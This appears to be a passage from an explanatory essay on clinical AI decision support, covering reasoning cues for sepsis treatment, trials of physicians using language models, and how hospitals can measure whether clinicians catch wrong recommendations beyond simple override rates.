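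Suppose the physician is considering a litre of fluid for the patient with sepsis. The software lists the readings that favour fluid, but also the patient's rising need for oxygen, the old scan showing a weak heart, and the lack of any heart scan since. The physician now has a reason to scan the heart again with ultrasound, which might settle the question.

This makes it harder to overlook the points against a plan. But a physician who never thinks of the right plan won't ask about it. The software could reduce this risk by prompting the physician to enter a second plan, though reading the evidence on it would take about as long as reading the evidence on the first. And if the software leans towards the physician's view, as Everett and colleagues suspected theirs did, it may list too few points against the plan.

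One of the sepsis displays in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* works partly in this way. The physician selects a combination of fluid and vasopressor, and the software reports how often similar patients received it, how many of them died, and whether their death rate differed significantly from the rate under other plans. It makes no recommendation if fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients received the plan, a sensible guard against drawing conclusions from tiny groups. But a physician who clicks through every combination can work out which one the software would recommend.

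Clinicians can do the same kind of questioning in a chat window, but they may not. Rahdari and colleagues found that their participants gave a language model plenty of detail about the case, then scanned its reply for one confirming fact and moved on. Participants engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist and required them to write it a formal note. Diagrams of the reasoning also drew more criticism than text did. The sample is small, and more criticism does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

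Access to a chatbot doesn't necessarily slow physicians down. In the 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with a language model took 519 seconds per case and those without one took 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Neither that difference nor the difference in scores was significant. Rahdari and colleagues cite a later trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 improved decisions about treatment and tests, but the physicians who had it spent longer on each case. They may have needed the extra time to use the advice properly, although comparing two trials can't establish that.

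### Reasoning cues in place of an answer

A recommendation condenses everything the software has found into one plan. Designers could instead show some of the findings separately. Sivaraman and colleagues call such pieces of information reasoning cues, and in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* they tried out eight:

- what is typical about this patient, compared with similar past patients
- what is unusual
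- the patient's risk of death, or of needing a vasopressor later
- whether that risk differs under a particular plan
- how often other clinicians chose that plan
- whether most clinicians agreed on one plan
- the mere mention of a plan
- a recommended plan

Researchers observed six intensive care teams on rounds, then asked 25 physicians training in intensive care to think aloud about four difficult sepsis cases. Each physician saw a different AI display in each of three cases and had no AI in the fourth.

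Different cues affected physicians' reasoning at different points. Some led them to resolve a contradiction in the data or consider an alternative, and others helped them settle on a plan. Physicians valued a cue when it gave them new information that was relevant to what they were trying to decide at that moment. A risk score is of little use to a physician who already knows the patient is very ill and is trying to decide whether the lungs can tolerate more fluid.

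The study describes how physicians reasoned, but it can't show which display leads to better treatment because only five or six physicians used each display on each case. The much larger sepsis experiment, where direct advice did best, is a reason for caution. Physicians must also combine separate cues themselves, which takes time and can lead to errors. A physician might see that a patient is unusual and that most clinicians gave fluid, but not know how much the first fact should count against the second.

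Cues therefore seem most promising for complex cases, where the sepsis software had no clear advantage over clinicians and withholding its answer would lose less accuracy. In routine cases, showing physicians a list of eight facts instead of a recommended dose gives them more to read and probably doesn't improve their decisions.

### A test of control

A hospital has to measure what its clinicians do to know whether they are in control, because it can't tell from the design of a screen. Three measurements provide most of the information it needs.

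To test clinicians' control, a hospital can compare their choices with and without advice. The cleanest way is to give clinicians written cases and randomly choose which ones include a recommendation, as in the sepsis experiment. If clinicians record a first judgement before seeing advice in their everyday work, the hospital can also count how often they change their minds. It then has to check whether the changes were improvements. In the physician-first group of Everett and colleagues, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Some of those changes may have come from reconsidering the case, so a few clinicians should reconsider their cases without advice for comparison.

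The hospital can also plant wrong recommendations in simulated cases and count how many of them clinicians catch. Most of the recommendations should be right. Otherwise a clinician could score well by rejecting everything, and the hospital would not learn how often its clinicians reject good advice. The errors should resemble the software's real ones, including omissions. Even so, clinicians who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual and catch more errors than they would in ordinary work.

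Finally, the hospital can time the reviews. If reading the discharge letter takes a minute and most approvals take eight seconds, clinicians can't be reading the letter before most approvals. A long review is weaker evidence that the clinician did read it, because they may have been on the telephone. Comparing review times for right and wrong recommendations is more informative. Clinicians who take no longer over the wrong ones probably haven't noticed anything odd.

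Van de Sande and colleagues would add a separate audit of how clinicians perform without the software. This would show whether a low catch rate reflects lost skill or how clinicians work with the software.

### Two hospitals that accept 95% of recommendations

Many hospitals already know how often clinicians override their software, but that figure doesn't show whether clinicians reject the recommendations that are wrong. Suppose two hospitals use the same software for 1,000 decisions each, and 60 of the recommendations at each hospital are wrong. At each hospital, clinicians accept 950 recommendations and reject 50. For simplicity, assume that clinicians who reject a wrong recommendation choose correctly and those who reject a right one choose wrongly.

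| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Right recommendations rejected | 2 of 940 | 38 of 940 |
| Correct final decisions | 986 | 914 |

The software alone would have made 940 correct decisions. Clinicians at Hospital A increased that number by 46, while those at Hospital B reduced it by 26. Both hospitals have the same override rate, so a manager who looked only at that rate would miss the difference.

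The override rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = (1 − a) × c + a × r

where a is the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that clinicians catch, and r the share of right ones that they reject. A hospital that knows only the override rate can't work out c. Even if it also knows that 6% of the advice is wrong, an override rate of 5% is compatible with any catch rate from zero to 83% (50 of 60).

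The override rate can still reveal a failure of review. If clinicians at a third hospital rejected only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations, they could have caught at most 10 of the 60 errors, or 17%. A very low override rate is therefore alarming when the software is often wrong, but good review would produce the same rate when the software is almost always right.

A simulation would distinguish the two hospitals fairly quickly. With 40 wrong recommendations among 200 cases, Hospital A's clinicians would catch about 32 and Hospital B's about 8. If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence intervals for the share caught are about 65% to 90% at Hospital A and about 10% to 35% at Hospital B. The intervals would be wider if a few clinicians made most of the decisions.

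Hospital B then has to find out which of the four conditions is missing. It can give clinicians new cases of the same kind with twice as much time. If they catch many more errors, the schedule allows too little time. If they don't, the hospital can add the missing information, such as discharge letters, to the screen and repeat the test. If clinicians still miss the errors with enough time and the right documents, they need training, or the software may simply be better at the task. If they catch the errors in simulation but sign off on similar ones on the ward, the hospital should look at what happens to clinicians who refuse to sign.

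While looking for the cause, Hospital B could let the software do less. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending a system's actions when the conditions that support them fail. For example, the software could go back to giving advice and stop preparing orders that need only a click.

Better review may take much more time. Suppose clinicians at Hospital A spend two minutes on each recommendation and those at Hospital B spend 20 seconds. Hospital A spends about 28 more hours per 1,000 decisions and gets 72 more of them right, which is about 23 extra minutes for each additional correct decision. That is worth the time if the errors are like the flecainide renewal. If the decisions are about acne cream, the clinicians could probably do more good by spending the 28 hours with other patients.
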